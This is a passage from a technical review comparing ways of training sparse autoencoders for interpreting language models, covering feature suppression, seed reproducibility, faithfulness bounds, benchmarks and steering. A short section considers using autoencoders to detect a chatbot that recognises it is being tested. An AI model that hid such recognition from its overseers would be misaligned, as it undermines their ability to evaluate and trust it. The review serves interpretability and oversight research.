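| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 10.0 | 12.0 | 86.0 | 98.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 80.5 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 97.0 |

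This explains the disagreement among the top-ranked latents but not in the rest of the dictionary. When Delisle and Tan removed the first component from the activations before training, agreement among the top 50 latents rose to at least 73% in every affected model, but agreement across all latents stayed between 44% and 68%.

Scores that measure what an SAE does are also a poor guide to whether its latents are reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on three language models with 5, 25 and 50 million tokens, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data often came close to the reference on reconstruction and on several standard benchmarks. The researchers counted a latent as recovered if it matched a reference latent under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule,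 which requires its encoder and decoder vectors to match those of the same reference latent, both with high cosine similarity.

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch. On Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK SAEs recovered only 2.2% of the reference SAE's latents after 5 million tokens, 16.9% after 25 million and 28.9% after 50 million. Without the requirement of a high cosine similarity, the figures rose to between 66.6% and 83.5%, but latents matched this way can respond to quite different things. One latent from a 5-million-token SAE responded to medical topics, while its match in the reference SAE responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists.

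The experiment varied the amount of data and did not compare seeds. The 500-million-token reference is a single run, so it is unclear how many latents even a second full-sized run would recover.

### What end-to-end training adds

Different training runs of a reconstruction-trained SAE produce nearly the same vector, because each has to approximate the same activation. They differ mostly in how they divide that vector among latents. Runs of an end-to-end SAE can also produce different vectors. The later layers then receive different inputs, so the runs differ in more than how they describe the same activation.

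If two reconstructions each have a cosine of c with the original activation, their cosine with each other is at least 2c² − 1. At c = 0.95 this lower limit is about 0.8, so the two reconstructions must be similar, but at c = 0.8 it is only 0.28. Comparing the reconstructions from two training runs on the same tokens shows whether the runs produce different vectors or divide the same vector differently. In the second case, the reconstructions are similar but the latents are not.

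The remedy that worked for Delisle and Tan is therefore unlikely to be enough here. Their penalty selects among the ways of writing a vector that the reconstruction loss has already determined. Braun and colleagues' end-to-end SAEs had an L1 penalty on the same coefficients, and two runs still disagreed. Determining the vector as well seems to require some reconstruction term, at the SAE's own layer or later, which is consistent with the good agreement between the SAEs trained with downstream reconstruction.

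More data might reduce the disagreement somewhat. At layer 6, Braun and colleagues found that doubling or halving the 400,000 training sequences made little difference to reconstruction-trained SAEs, while the purely end-to-end SAE was still improving at 800,000. So the end-to-end SAEs in the seed comparison may have been further from convergence than the others. Ghosh and colleagues also found that latents keep changing long after the scores have leveled off.

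More training data does not guarantee that two SAEs will learn the same latents. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of the same data end up with the same latents under four conditions. Both runs must have the same objective, and their average loss over the training data must approach the true average as the data grows. Training must also get close to the best solution, and all the best solutions must have the same encoder and decoder directions, apart from the order of the latents. An end-to-end loss can violate the last condition because different sets of latents can tie for the lowest loss, so two runs could both reach that loss with different latents.

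### Right outputs from the wrong mechanism

Agreement between runs does not prove that they are correct either, because every run may find the same wrong solution if the loss favours it. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example for transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. The note is informal and preliminary, but the example is simple enough to follow by hand.

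The layer to be imitated computes the absolute value of each input number. Two ReLU units per number do this exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Each input is a list of numbers that are mostly zero and otherwise random between −1 and 1. A transcoder with a sparsity penalty learns the two units per number almost perfectly. Olah then made one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. At a frequency of 5%, the transcoder acquired a new latent that fires on p and writes p:

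contribution to y = p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Here p·x is the sum of the first three numbers, and λ and b are learned. The three latents that should have handled these numbers shifted so that they stay off when p appears. The transcoder has memorised p, an input that the original layer does not treat specially.

The sparsity penalty makes memorising worthwhile. The correct mechanism needs three active latents on p, each with value 1, for a total of 3. The memorising latent replaces all three, and with a decoder direction of length one its value is only √3, or about 1.7. Olah found that the product of the sparsity penalty and the frequency of the repeated input determined whether such latents appeared.

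The output is exactly right on p, and the error appears only when the input changes a little. Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2, so that the latent has value 1 on p. If the first number drops from 1 to 0.9, the correct output starts with (0.9, 1, 1), but the memorising latent now has value 0.9 and writes (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Someone tracing the cause of the second output would wrongly conclude that it depends on the first input.

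Olah proposes penalising the difference between the two Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Comparing the effects of small random changes to the input approximates this penalty with little compute. In the toy problem, the penalty removed the memorising latent, though the latents for the three affected numbers remained slightly off. Olah doubts that an exact match would be desirable in a real model, because superposition adds small, meaningless entries to the true Jacobian. A transcoder can also produce large slopes from latents that are barely active.

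Unlike a transcoder, an SAE replaces an activation and leaves the later layers' weights alone. Olah considers SAEs safer for this reason, because as long as the latents explain the activations, they are a valid account of what the activations contain. A purely end-to-end SAE may lack this protection, since it does not have to reconstruct the activations. Its training also constrains the computation less than a transcoder's does. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms, which can differ widely but would probably have to be the same if their memory had to match after every step. A transcoder has to match after one layer, while an end-to-end SAE before layer 2 of GPT-2 small has to match only after ten. Downstream reconstruction terms add checks at the layers in between.

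The Jacobian idea also suggests testing a trained end-to-end SAE by adding a small change to the original activation and comparing how the model's output changes with and without the SAE in place. An SAE may reasonably filter out random changes as noise, so changes along directions the model is known to use, such as the difference between French and English text, are more informative.

### Guarantees about predictions

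It is possible to prove something about how well a model's behaviour survives an SAE. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive an upper bound on the original model's expected loss on new text, using measurements taken with the SAE inserted. With high probability,

loss of the original model ≤ loss with the SAE + loss gap + Δ · mismatch rate + sampling margin

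The loss gap is the average absolute difference between the two models' losses on the same sequence. To measure the mismatch rate, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal first run a separate set of calibration texts and collect every latent that is among the 64 strongest at any point. The mismatch rate is how often a latent outside this pool is among the 64 strongest on new text. Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. The sampling margin shrinks as the number of test sequences grows.

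For an SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the loss with the SAE was 6.21 bits per token, the loss gap was 0.92 and the mismatch term was 0.05. With a margin of 0.75 for 10,000 test sequences, the bound is 7.92 bits. This is informative because guessing uniformly among all tokens would give a loss of 16.97 bits. At layer 4, the loss gap alone was 10.4 bits, and no amount of test data would bring the bound below the loss from uniform guessing. The bound also depends on the size of the calibration pool. With only 0.28 million calibration tokens at layer 30, the mismatch rate was 25% and the bound rose to 12.05 bits.

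The proof assumes that the test sequences are independent draws from one distribution, and that the model, the SAE and the pool were fixed before the sequences were drawn. It also needs a bounded loss, which Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal obtain by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution. They weight the two equally in all their experiments. The guarantee no longer applies if the SAE is later used on a different kind of text.

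The bound shows how much certainty is lost by going through the SAE. It is not a tight estimate of the model's loss, which is easy to measure directly (5.29 bits here). Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal restrict their notion of faithfulness to predictions. An end-to-end SAE should do very well on the bound, since training minimises the divergence that drives both the loss with the SAE and the loss gap. But two end-to-end SAEs with different latents and different effects on the later layers could get the same bound. The loss gap also compares whole sequences, so better predictions on some tokens can hide worse ones on others.

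Their layer-by-layer analysis bears more directly on computation. They inserted SAEs at different depths of Llama-3-8B and measured how far the model diverged from the original over the next few layers. At layers 4 and 8, the later layers amplified the initial error until it exceeded 11 bits at the output. At layers 24 to 30, the error started small and barely grew. In GPT-2 small, the bounds hardly depended on depth, so the pattern may be specific to the model and its SAEs.

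### When the SAE improves the predictions

An inserted SAE can even make the model better at predicting text. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one TopK SAE on activations from layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each token, they scored each layer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the next token's log-probability with respect to that activation. They reconstructed the activation only at the highest-scoring layer, which they took to be the most relevant to the prediction. With 64 active latents, cross-entropy was 0.20 lower than the unmodified model's, while an ordinary TopK SAE at layer 11 raised it by 0.10.

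The KL divergence from the original model was much worse, at 495 compared with 109 for the ordinary SAE. These appear to be totals over 512-token sequences, which would be about 1 and 0.2 nats per token. The model with the end-to-end SAE therefore predicted the text better but behaved less like the model the SAE was supposed to explain. When Zeng and colleagues froze the encoder and fine-tuned the decoder with a KL term, the divergence fell to 98, but the improvement in prediction disappeared, with cross-entropy 0.07 above the original model's.

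The method has an obvious weakness, because it uses the true next token to choose the layer. The choice could leak information about the answer. Zeng and colleagues tested this by repeating everything with the model's own top guess in place of the true token. Cross-entropy fell by 0.206, against 0.197 before, so the effect does not need the answer. A breakdown by token supports this:

| Tokens | Layer chosen with the true next token | Layer chosen with the model's top guess |
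|---|---|---|
| Top guess correct | −0.438 | −0.469 |
| Top guess wrong | +0.144 | +0.167 |

All of the gain is on tokens that the model already predicted correctly. Knowing the true token could help choose the layer only when the model's top guess is wrong, which the averages imply happened on about 41% of tokens. On those tokens it made a difference of 0.023 nats, or about 0.01 nats averaged over all tokens. That is smaller than the 0.031 difference between the two SAEs on tokens where both used the same target, so any leak is too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs.

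Using the model's guess instead of the correct answer is still circular, because the model's final prediction decides which earlier layer to change, and this cannot happen when the model runs normally. The choice of layer alone does not produce the gain, since applying the same rule to ordinary SAEs trained separately at each layer raised cross-entropy by 0.08. The reconstructions also amplified the part of the activation that points along the gradient by a median factor of 1.28 and shrank the rest to 0.87 of its size. This strengthens the prediction the model was already going to make. Zeng and colleagues describe it as removing components irrelevant to the prediction, and show that adding them back raises cross-entropy by 0.33.

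Strengthening the top guess can lower the average loss only if the original probabilities fit the text imperfectly, which seems likely here. The published cross-entropies imply a cross-entropy of about 3.98 for the unmodified Llama model, higher than the 3.139 that Braun and colleagues measured for GPT-2 small, which has about a tenth as many parameters. This comparison is rough because the two measurements use different tokens and texts. But all four models in which Zeng and colleagues found the effect were tuned to follow instructions and then tested on ordinary web text. Strengthening the top guess might lower the loss less in a model trained only to predict such text.

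The KL term in the end-to-end loss penalises an SAE for changing the model's predictions, even when the change improves them. If cross-entropy on real text replaced the KL term, training could reward the SAE for correcting the model. A drop in cross-entropy when the SAE is inserted is therefore a reason to check the KL divergence and the error at later layers before interpreting any latents.

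## How the changed features affect interpretation

People mostly interpret an SAE's latents one at a time. They look at the text on which a latent fires, name the latent, and rely on that name in an explanation or an experiment. Feature suppression can make a latent harder to name, make the obvious name wrong, or remove a latent that someone was looking for.

### Automated interpretability

Braun and colleagues tested how easily about 200 randomly chosen latents per SAE can be named. For each latent, they gave GPT-4 Turbo the five passages on which it fired most strongly and asked for an explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the explanation to predict the latent's activations on 20 strongly activating passages, and the quality of the predictions gave the latent its score. The table shows the average score of the end-to-end SAE with downstream reconstruction minus that of the reconstruction-trained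 SAE, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Layer | SAEs with similar L0 | SAEs with similar cross-entropy increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| 6 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| 10 | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.08) |

When the end-to-end and reconstruction-trained SAEs have similar L0, their interpretability scores show no detectable difference, though the intervals allow for one of about 0.05 in either direction. At similar cross-entropy increase, the end-to-end SAE scores higher at layers 2 and 6. Sparsity is the most likely reason, because the end-to-end SAE has only about half as many active latents at those layers and its advantage disappears when L0 is similar. Layer 10 fits this explanation less well. The scores there are almost equal, even though the reconstruction-trained SAE has 163 active latents per token and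 the end-to-end SAE has 70, the widest gap of the three layers.

Choosing the downstream SAE for how well it preserves the model's predictions therefore does not reduce readability, by this measure. Braun and colleagues did not score the purely end-to-end SAEs, which suppress features the most.

Most suppression would not lower an average interpretability score. The sample contains only latents that exist, so an omitted feature contributes no low score, and its absence may even raise the average. For example, if a fifth of a dictionary's latents score 0.1 and the rest score 0.4, the average is 0.34. If training drops the first group, the average rises to 0.40, although no latent has become easier to interpret. Shrinkage doesn't change the score either, because the method that Braun and colleagues adapted scores predictions by correlation, which stays the same when every activation is halved.

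The score doesn't detect substitution either, but for a different reason. It measures how well the explanation predicts when a latent fires, without testing what the latent writes. In the French example, the explanation "French text" would get a perfect score for a latent that fires on French text and pushes towards "le". The latent also fires strongly on the test passages, so an explanation that is too broad loses few points.

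Even for ordinary SAEs, a good automated interpretability score is weak evidence that training has found meaningful features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs with random features match trained ones on this score.

### Results on SAEBench

Other tests measure whether latents are useful for particular tasks. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collects eight such tests, and Karvonen used them to compare training objectives on Gemma-2-2B. Five of them matter most here.

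RAVEL tests whether an SAE separates related facts. For example, the test learns which latent values to copy from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan. The model should still give French as the language spoken in Paris. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

Feature absorption happens when one concept implies another. The word "snake" starts with S, so an SAE can use one fewer active latent by having its "snake" latent also write the "starts with S" direction. The general "starts with S" latent then doesn't fire on "snake", which is an omission on particular tokens. *Feature Hedging* (2025) notes that SAEBench also counts partial absorption, where the general latent fires too weakly, which is shrinkage on particular tokens. A lower absorption score is better.

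Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained to predict a person's profession only on data in which profession and gender went together. It sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much better the classifier predicts profession. Targeted probe perturbation trains one classifier per profession, sets the latents that matter most to one of them to zero, and checks that the others still work. Sparse probing measures how well one or a few latents can predict a label.

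Karvonen trained TopK SAEs on 500 million tokens with reconstruction loss alone, with reconstruction loss and KL fine-tuning at the end, or end to end throughout. The end-to-end SAEs, which kept squared error in the loss, reached similar cross-entropy to the fine-tuned ones but did notably worse on RAVEL, absorption, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal.

In a second experiment, he took SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues had trained on reconstruction and fine-tuned them for 15 million tokens. ReLU SAEs improved substantially on sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse on spurious correlation removal. TopK SAEs changed less, and mostly in the opposite direction.

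How much to trust these findings depends on how reliable the measures are. Chanin (2026) audited six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, first by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents set to zero, two single-run scores must differ by 0.083 before the difference is reliable, and the average score was 0.094. For RAVEL, a difference of 0.004 is enough.

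Chanin then trained SAEs on artificial activations whose true features he knew. An SAE with perfect features scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Scores on targeted probe perturbation, at its usual setting, were unrelated to how well the SAEs had recovered the true features. When he zeroed 500 latents, scores on both metrics also fell as an SAE trained for longer. He recommends against using either metric.

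| Measure | End-to-end throughout | KL fine-tuning, ReLU | KL fine-tuning, TopK | Chanin's audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | Worse | Better | Worse | Low noise |
| Absorption | Worse | – | – | Not audited |
| Spurious correlation removal | Worse | Worse | Better | Unreliable |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Worse | Worse | Better | Unreliable |
| Sparse probing | – | Better | – | Sound, but poor at separating similar SAEs |

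A dash means that Karvonen singled out no clear change. His results support the doubts about the two unreliable measures. Fine-tuning raised both for the TopK SAEs in the second experiment but lowered both somewhat in the first, which also used TopK SAEs. Without these two measures, the case against end-to-end training depends on RAVEL and absorption, which agree with each other.

Karvonen suggests that fine-tuning helps ReLU SAEs more because they reconstruct activations less accurately to begin with and their L1 penalty shrinks the latents, leaving more error for the KL term to correct.

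One of Karvonen's two possible explanations for the end-to-end SAEs' poor scores is that correlations between tokens in a training batch may harm the latents. Reconstruction training can store activations from many texts and shuffle them, but end-to-end training needs whole sequences, so each batch contains tokens from the same few texts.

This reading is hard to reconcile with his own set-up. All three kinds of SAE in the first experiment trained on the same unshuffled data in the same order, so the SAEs trained only on reconstruction also saw correlated tokens and still did better. Correlated tokens could explain the gap only if they harm KL training more than reconstruction training. He also raised the batch size from 2 to 32 sequences in a fine-tuning run, and the SAEBench scores barely changed. This test is weaker because the SAEs had already trained on shuffled activations.

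Alternatively, the end-to-end SAEs may have learned features that are closer to what the model computes with but harder to interpret. A model's own features may be more entangled than the concepts that benchmarks look for, so sparse probing and automated interpretability could well give lower scores to an SAE that captures those features more faithfully. The RAVEL results are harder to explain this way, because RAVEL edits the latents, runs the rest of the model and checks the answer. Editing the latents of the reconstruction-trained SAEs more often changed the country of Paris without changing its language. The activations must therefore separate the two attributes in a way that the later layers use, and the end-to-end SAEs captured that separation less well.

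Neither reading explains the absorption result. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that wider and sparser SAEs absorb more, but Karvonen's SAEs had the same width and number of active latents under every objective. Nobody seems to have run SAEBench on SAEs trained on KL alone, which have no reconstruction term to limit the damage.

### How strongly end-to-end latents affect the output

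If end-to-end SAEs find the features that matter most to the model's predictions, changing those features should change the predictions more. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested this in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, using the SAEs of Braun and colleagues before layer 6 of GPT-2 small. On about 2 million tokens, they picked a random latent that was inactive in the passage and added its decoder direction to the original activation. They increased the length of the addition step by step to 101, compared with an average distance of 82 between two real activations, and measured the KL divergence from the unmodified output.

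The closest comparison used one SAE of each kind, each with about 30 active latents per token. Latents from the purely end-to-end SAE changed the output least of the three, but still more than random directions did. When the addition was small, latents from the reconstruction-trained SAE had more effect than those from the SAE trained with downstream reconstruction, and this difference narrowed as the addition grew.

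Lee and Heimersheim had expected the opposite. They attribute the result to end-to-end latents pointing in more evenly spread directions. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, and a random direction has little overlap with the ones that GPT-2 is sensitive to. Braun and colleagues did find more spread at layer 6, where the average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary was 0.17 lower in the end-to-end SAE than in the reconstruction-trained one. The difference was only 0.04 when end-to-end training also included downstream reconstruction.

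They add that comparing SAEs at the same L0 may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs preserve the model's predictions better at a given L0. This choice probably favours the reconstruction-trained SAE. Latents had less effect at higher L0 in every kind of SAE, and a reconstruction-trained SAE needs an L0 of about 69 to preserve predictions as well as an end-to-end SAE with an L0 of 28. A comparison at equal cross-entropy increase would therefore use reconstruction-trained latents that have less effect, which might close the gap.

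The experiment also adds latents to full-length activations in passages where they don't belong, whereas the SAE uses them in shortened reconstructions. The result is therefore better evidence about steering, where people do much the same thing to the unmodified model, than about whether the latents explain the model's ordinary predictions.

In a second test in the same paper, Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations in the direction of each SAE's own reconstruction error, beyond the length of the actual error. For the end-to-end SAEs, the output changed little up to a length of about 50 and then changed sharply. Shrinkage would produce this pattern. If the error mostly shortens the activation, moving further along it shortens the activation more, and layer normalisation compensates for this until little of the activation remains.

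### Labels from the input and labels from the output

An explanation of a latent can describe the text that activates it or the words that it makes more likely. Liu, Li and colleagues (*From Input to Output*, 2026) wrote both kinds of label for the same 250 latents, sampled evenly from layers 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24 of reconstruction-trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. A language-model agent proposed an input label and tested it on prompts that should activate the latent and on similar prompts that should not. For the output label, the agent amplified the latent in a context where it was active and recorded which words became more likely. The agent had up to ten rounds to revise labels that failed.

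For 215 latents, both the label for what the latent responds to and the label for what it promotes passed. The two labels expressed the same concept in only 29.3% of these, such as a latent that responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone". In 63.7%, the labels differed but had an understandable connection. For example, one latent responds to tourism and promotes place names such as Malibu and Kauai. In the remaining 7%, no connection was apparent. One of these latents responds to "progress" but promotes British spellings and words such as "whilst".

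A latent's input and output labels normally differ, so a mismatch in one latent doesn't show substitution. The substitute in the French example would have the input label "French text" and the output label "le", but so might a good latent in a reconstruction-trained SAE. Detecting substitution from labels would require finding a higher rate of disagreement in the end-to-end SAE than in a reconstruction-trained SAE on the same layer. With 200 latents from each SAE and a base rate near 64%, the two rates would have to differ by more than about 9 percentage points to stand out from sampling error. Nobody appears to have made this comparison.

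The layer has to match because the balance between the two roles changes with depth. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (*SAEs Are Good for Steering*, 2025) sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, again from reconstruction-trained SAEs. They projected each decoder direction onto the vocabulary to list the words it would promote directly. A latent got a high input score if those words also activated it, and a high output score if amplifying it made them more likely in the model's output. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and few latents scored high on both.

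An early latent with a low output score can still change the model's prediction through later layers, in ways that its direct projection does not capture. End-to-end training should keep such a latent but may suppress one that has no effect by any route.

### Explaining one output

End-to-end SAEs are best suited to explaining why a model produced a particular output. Researchers do this by tracing a circuit, the small set of latents and connections that produced the output. Whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct goes into an "error node". Karvonen points out that this node is often among the largest contributors and may hide something essential, since nobody can interpret it. An SAE that keeps the output closer to the original leaves less of the output attributed to the error node.

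Shrinkage distorts a circuit traced in the model with the SAE inserted. With the purely end-to-end SAEs on GPT-2 small, the outputs of later layers have about 3.2 times their usual weight relative to the residual stream at layer 6, and nearly 7 times at layer 10. The later layers will therefore appear to contribute more to the result than they do in the original model.

A missing feature does no harm to a circuit if the output being explained doesn't depend on it. The relevant measure is the KL divergence on the prompt being explained, not the average across prompts. Even when that KL is low, the SAE may have dropped two features that cancel each other, such as one for a wrong answer and one that overrides it. The circuit will then show a direct path to the right answer.

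Substitution harms interpretation the most because the circuit can still reproduce the model's output, which is the usual test. In the French example, the circuit would contain a latent for "le" but none for the language. Testing the circuit on changed prompts can expose this. If the prompt is changed so that the next word should be "chat", and the model still uses its French feature, a latent that only promotes "le" will give the wrong prediction.

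This problem may be worse for features that carry out an operation instead of holding a fact. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for latents in Gemma-2-2B that are active whenever the model copies a word from earlier in the prompt or applies a rule stated there. They removed each latent in many contexts and recorded how the logits changed. The changes mostly pointed in widely different directions, as one would expect if the latent helps the model copy and the copied word is different each time. A latent that promotes one fixed word cannot do the same job, but an SAE could imitate the output with a separate latent for every copied word. A reader would then see the individual words but not that the model is copying.

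After removing a latent, Hoang and colleagues compared the output with the output from the SAE's full reconstruction. Comparing it with the output from the original activation would have mixed the effect of the latent with the effect of the reconstruction error. This matters more for end-to-end SAEs, because their reconstructions are much further from the activations.

### Steering

Steering means adding a latent's direction to the activation to push the model's behaviour towards a concept. Researchers usually set the amount to a multiple of some latent activation measured on the prompt, and shrinkage makes that measured value too small. Suppose an activation has length 100 and its strongest latent should have the value 40. An SAE that shrinks everything to 0.31 of its proper size gives a reconstruction of length 31 and a latent value of 12.4. Adding 12.4 to the reconstruction has the same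 relative effect as adding 40 to the original activation. If the researcher adds 12.4 to the original activation instead, the steering is less than a third as strong as intended, and the latent may look useless for steering.

After that correction, a latent's effect on the output matters more than what activates it. When Arad and colleagues strongly amplified a latent that fires on the word "primary", the model repeated "school". Amplifying a latent that promotes words about hair produced fluent sentences about a girl with messy hair. Removing latents with low output scores raised the steering score of an SAE at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.075.

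Nobody has tested whether end-to-end training yields more latents with high output scores, as might be expected, and the small effects that Lee and Heimersheim measured are evidence against it. Substitution could even help with steering, since a latent that pushes the output directly towards "le" is useful for producing that word, provided that the person using it does not think it controls French in general.

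When an SAE omits a feature, steering suffers less than reading does, since a researcher can also take the direction for a known concept from the original activations. Steering is limited more by the inconsistent effects of latents, which are a problem for every kind of SAE. Hoang and colleagues tested ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, all trained on reconstruction, and in each of them few latents changed the logits in the same direction from one context to the next. Latents tied to stored facts, such as which country a city is in, were more consistent than those tied to operations, but even their effects usually spanned several directions.

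### Probing for what the model represents

Researchers may want to know whether a model represents something at all, such as whether it has inferred that the writer of a text is a child. They can use a shrunken latent to detect this well enough once they adjust its threshold. If the latent is omitted, they will wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the concept. With substitution, they will correctly conclude that it does, but be misled about how.

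If the concept has labels, it is better to train a classifier on the original activations than to use the SAE. Chanin cites work showing that classifiers built on SAE latents do worse than logistic regression on the activations when labels are scarce or noisy, and when the test data differ from the training data. A classifier on the original activations is also unaffected by the SAE's suppression. It can still pick up information that the model never uses, so a claim about the model's computation requires an ablation in the original model.

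A missing latent can also mean that other latents represent the feature's content. Karvonen's RAVEL results suggest that this is worth considering even when the loss includes reconstruction error.

### Searching for what the model does not express

SAEs appeal to many people because they might reveal something nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe tests for something chosen in advance. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends SAEs for this purpose. One such use is to look for information that the model holds but isn't currently showing in its output. For example, a chatbot might recognise that a question comes from a test and still answer in the usual way.

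End-to-end training is poorly suited to this because it removes the features that have no effect on the output. The earlier example was a feature of strength 5 that affects the output on only some of the tokens where it is present. By the single-feature formula, it keeps its latent only if it affects the output on more than 2% of those tokens. A recognition that changes the model's behaviour once in a thousand times has a share of 0.1%, far below that threshold.

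The training text makes this worse because web text contains few situations in which a chatbot would act on such a recognition. The recognition may therefore have no effect on the output during training, even if it has a large effect in use. Training on conversations in which the information does change the output would help, but collecting them requires already knowing roughly what to look for.

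The SAE may also omit features that cancel each other. For example, if one component represents that a statement is false and another overrides it, the SAE may have no latent for either. Someone using the SAE to look for a difference between what the model represents and what it outputs would then find none.

A reconstruction-trained SAE is the better tool for finding information that the model represents but does not express in its output, although it can miss a faint feature that accounts for little variance. An end-to-end SAE that is also trained to reconstruct downstream activations should preserve more of this information than one trained on output divergence alone. It can still lose a high-variance direction when the downstream weight is small, as it did with the first principal component at layer 10.

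### The dispute over functional importance

Whether these omissions are a fault depends on what an SAE is for. Braun and colleagues call a feature functionally important if it helps to explain the network's behaviour on the training distribution, and they think SAEs should learn such features first. Their best evidence is that, at the same L0 between 50 and 300, both kinds of end-to-end SAE increased cross-entropy by less than 45% as much as the reconstruction-trained SAE did.

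A defender of this view could also argue that nothing is missing. The activations at layer 6 contain traces of everything that earlier layers wrote, and a classifier may be able to detect some of this information even though no later layer uses it. If nothing in the model uses a direction, it is unclear in what sense the model represents anything with it.

One objection is that the end-to-end loss can't show that a direction never affects the output. Training averages the loss over web text, and a direction that is idle there may decide the output on a prompt that web text doesn't contain. Predicting how a model will act in a new situation requires the features that could matter there. One can accept this objection and still count only functionally important features, but a purely end-to-end SAE can't be treated as a complete list of them.

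Braun and colleagues anticipate a related complaint, that other researchers already used cross-entropy increase to judge SAEs and a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it. They reply that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of the network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for performance directly. Later results weaken this reply. Karvonen's end-to-end and fine-tuned SAEs had similar cross-entropy but quite different RAVEL and absorption scores. Ghosh and colleagues likewise found that SAEs can score well on functional measures long before their latents settle. Many different sets of latents can therefore perform well.

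No SAE captures everything a model represents, so the view that an interpreter needs all of it has a weakness too. Reconstruction training selects features by variance, which few people would defend as a measure of what a model represents. Its advantage over end-to-end training is that the selection doesn't depend on which outputs the training text happened to require.

Braun and colleagues moved some way towards this position. They write that the downstream reconstruction terms may lead an SAE to learn less functionally important features, but they still preferred the variant with those terms because its activations in later layers stay closer to the original model's.

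## Choosing a training objective that limits suppression

An SAE that explains the model's output with very few latents tends to represent the activations less faithfully, and it takes longer to train. Training objectives differ in how they balance the number of latents against faithfulness and training time.

### Training on the output alone

Purely end-to-end training gives the sparsest account of the output. Among the SAEs that Braun and colleagues matched on cross-entropy increase, the end-to-end ones needed less than half as many active latents per token as the reconstruction-trained ones, but they took two to three times as long to train on the same text:

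| SAE inserted before | L0: reconstruction-trained | L0: end-to-end | L0: with downstream reconstruction | Hours: reconstruction-trained | Hours: end-to-end | Hours: with downstream reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 73.5 | 33.4 | 36.2 | 3.8 | 12.4 | 12.5 |
| Layer 6 | 69.4 | 27.5 | 36.8 | 4.8 | 11.3 | 11.4 |
| Layer 10 | 162.7 | 62.3 | 70.2 | 5.3 | 10.2 | 10.3 |

The slowdown is worst for SAEs at early layers, because training an SAE on reconstruction requires running only the layers before it, whereas training one end to end requires running the whole model and backpropagating through every layer after the SAE. Adding the downstream reconstruction loss takes only a few more minutes, because end-to-end training already computes the later activations.

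The gap in training time between ordinary and end-to-end SAEs widens on larger models. Kaneko and colleagues trained several kinds of SAE on a billion tokens each and report that an ordinary SAE took 2.1 hours on GPT-2 Large, while an end-to-end one took 8.4. On Gemma-2-2B, the times were 8.2 and 50 hours.

These figures compare training on equal amounts of text, and the comparison changes if the goal is to reach a given cross-entropy. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen and colleagues trained both kinds of SAE on Gemma-2-2B with 64 active latents. The end-to-end SAE brought the model's cross-entropy down to 2.60 in 37 hours and to 2.57 after 243 hours. The reconstruction-trained SAE took 59 hours to reach 2.60 and never reached 2.59. Using more compute to train a larger dictionary didn't noticeably improve reconstruction training on this measure either, when Braun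 and colleagues went from 60 to 100 times the width of the residual stream at layer 6 of GPT-2 small.

All three kinds of suppression remain. The number of live latents is a poor guide to how much an SAE has omitted because it also depends on the optimiser. Braun and colleagues found that learning rates above their default of 0.0005 left fewer live latents at the same performance, for every kind of SAE. They kept the default because higher rates could make L0 rise gradually during training. The end-to-end losses also produced larger gradients in most cases, which may have similarly reduced the number of live latents.

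The order of the arguments in the KL divergence affects omission and is easy to change. Kaneko and colleagues put the original distribution first. This order gives a larger penalty for dropping features whose only effect is to keep unlikely tokens possible, so it is the better choice when omission is a concern.

### Adding reconstruction at later layers

Adding a downstream reconstruction loss keeps the later layers' activations close to the original model's and leads separate training runs to learn similar latents. However, it raises L0 slightly and only partly restores the norm of the activations.

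How much the downstream terms reduce suppression depends on their weight, β. The loss divides β by the number of remaining layers, so each later layer gets a weight of 0.25 for the SAE at layer 2, 0.42 at layer 6 and only 0.025 at layer 10. Braun and colleagues halved the weight of the KL term when they included the downstream terms.

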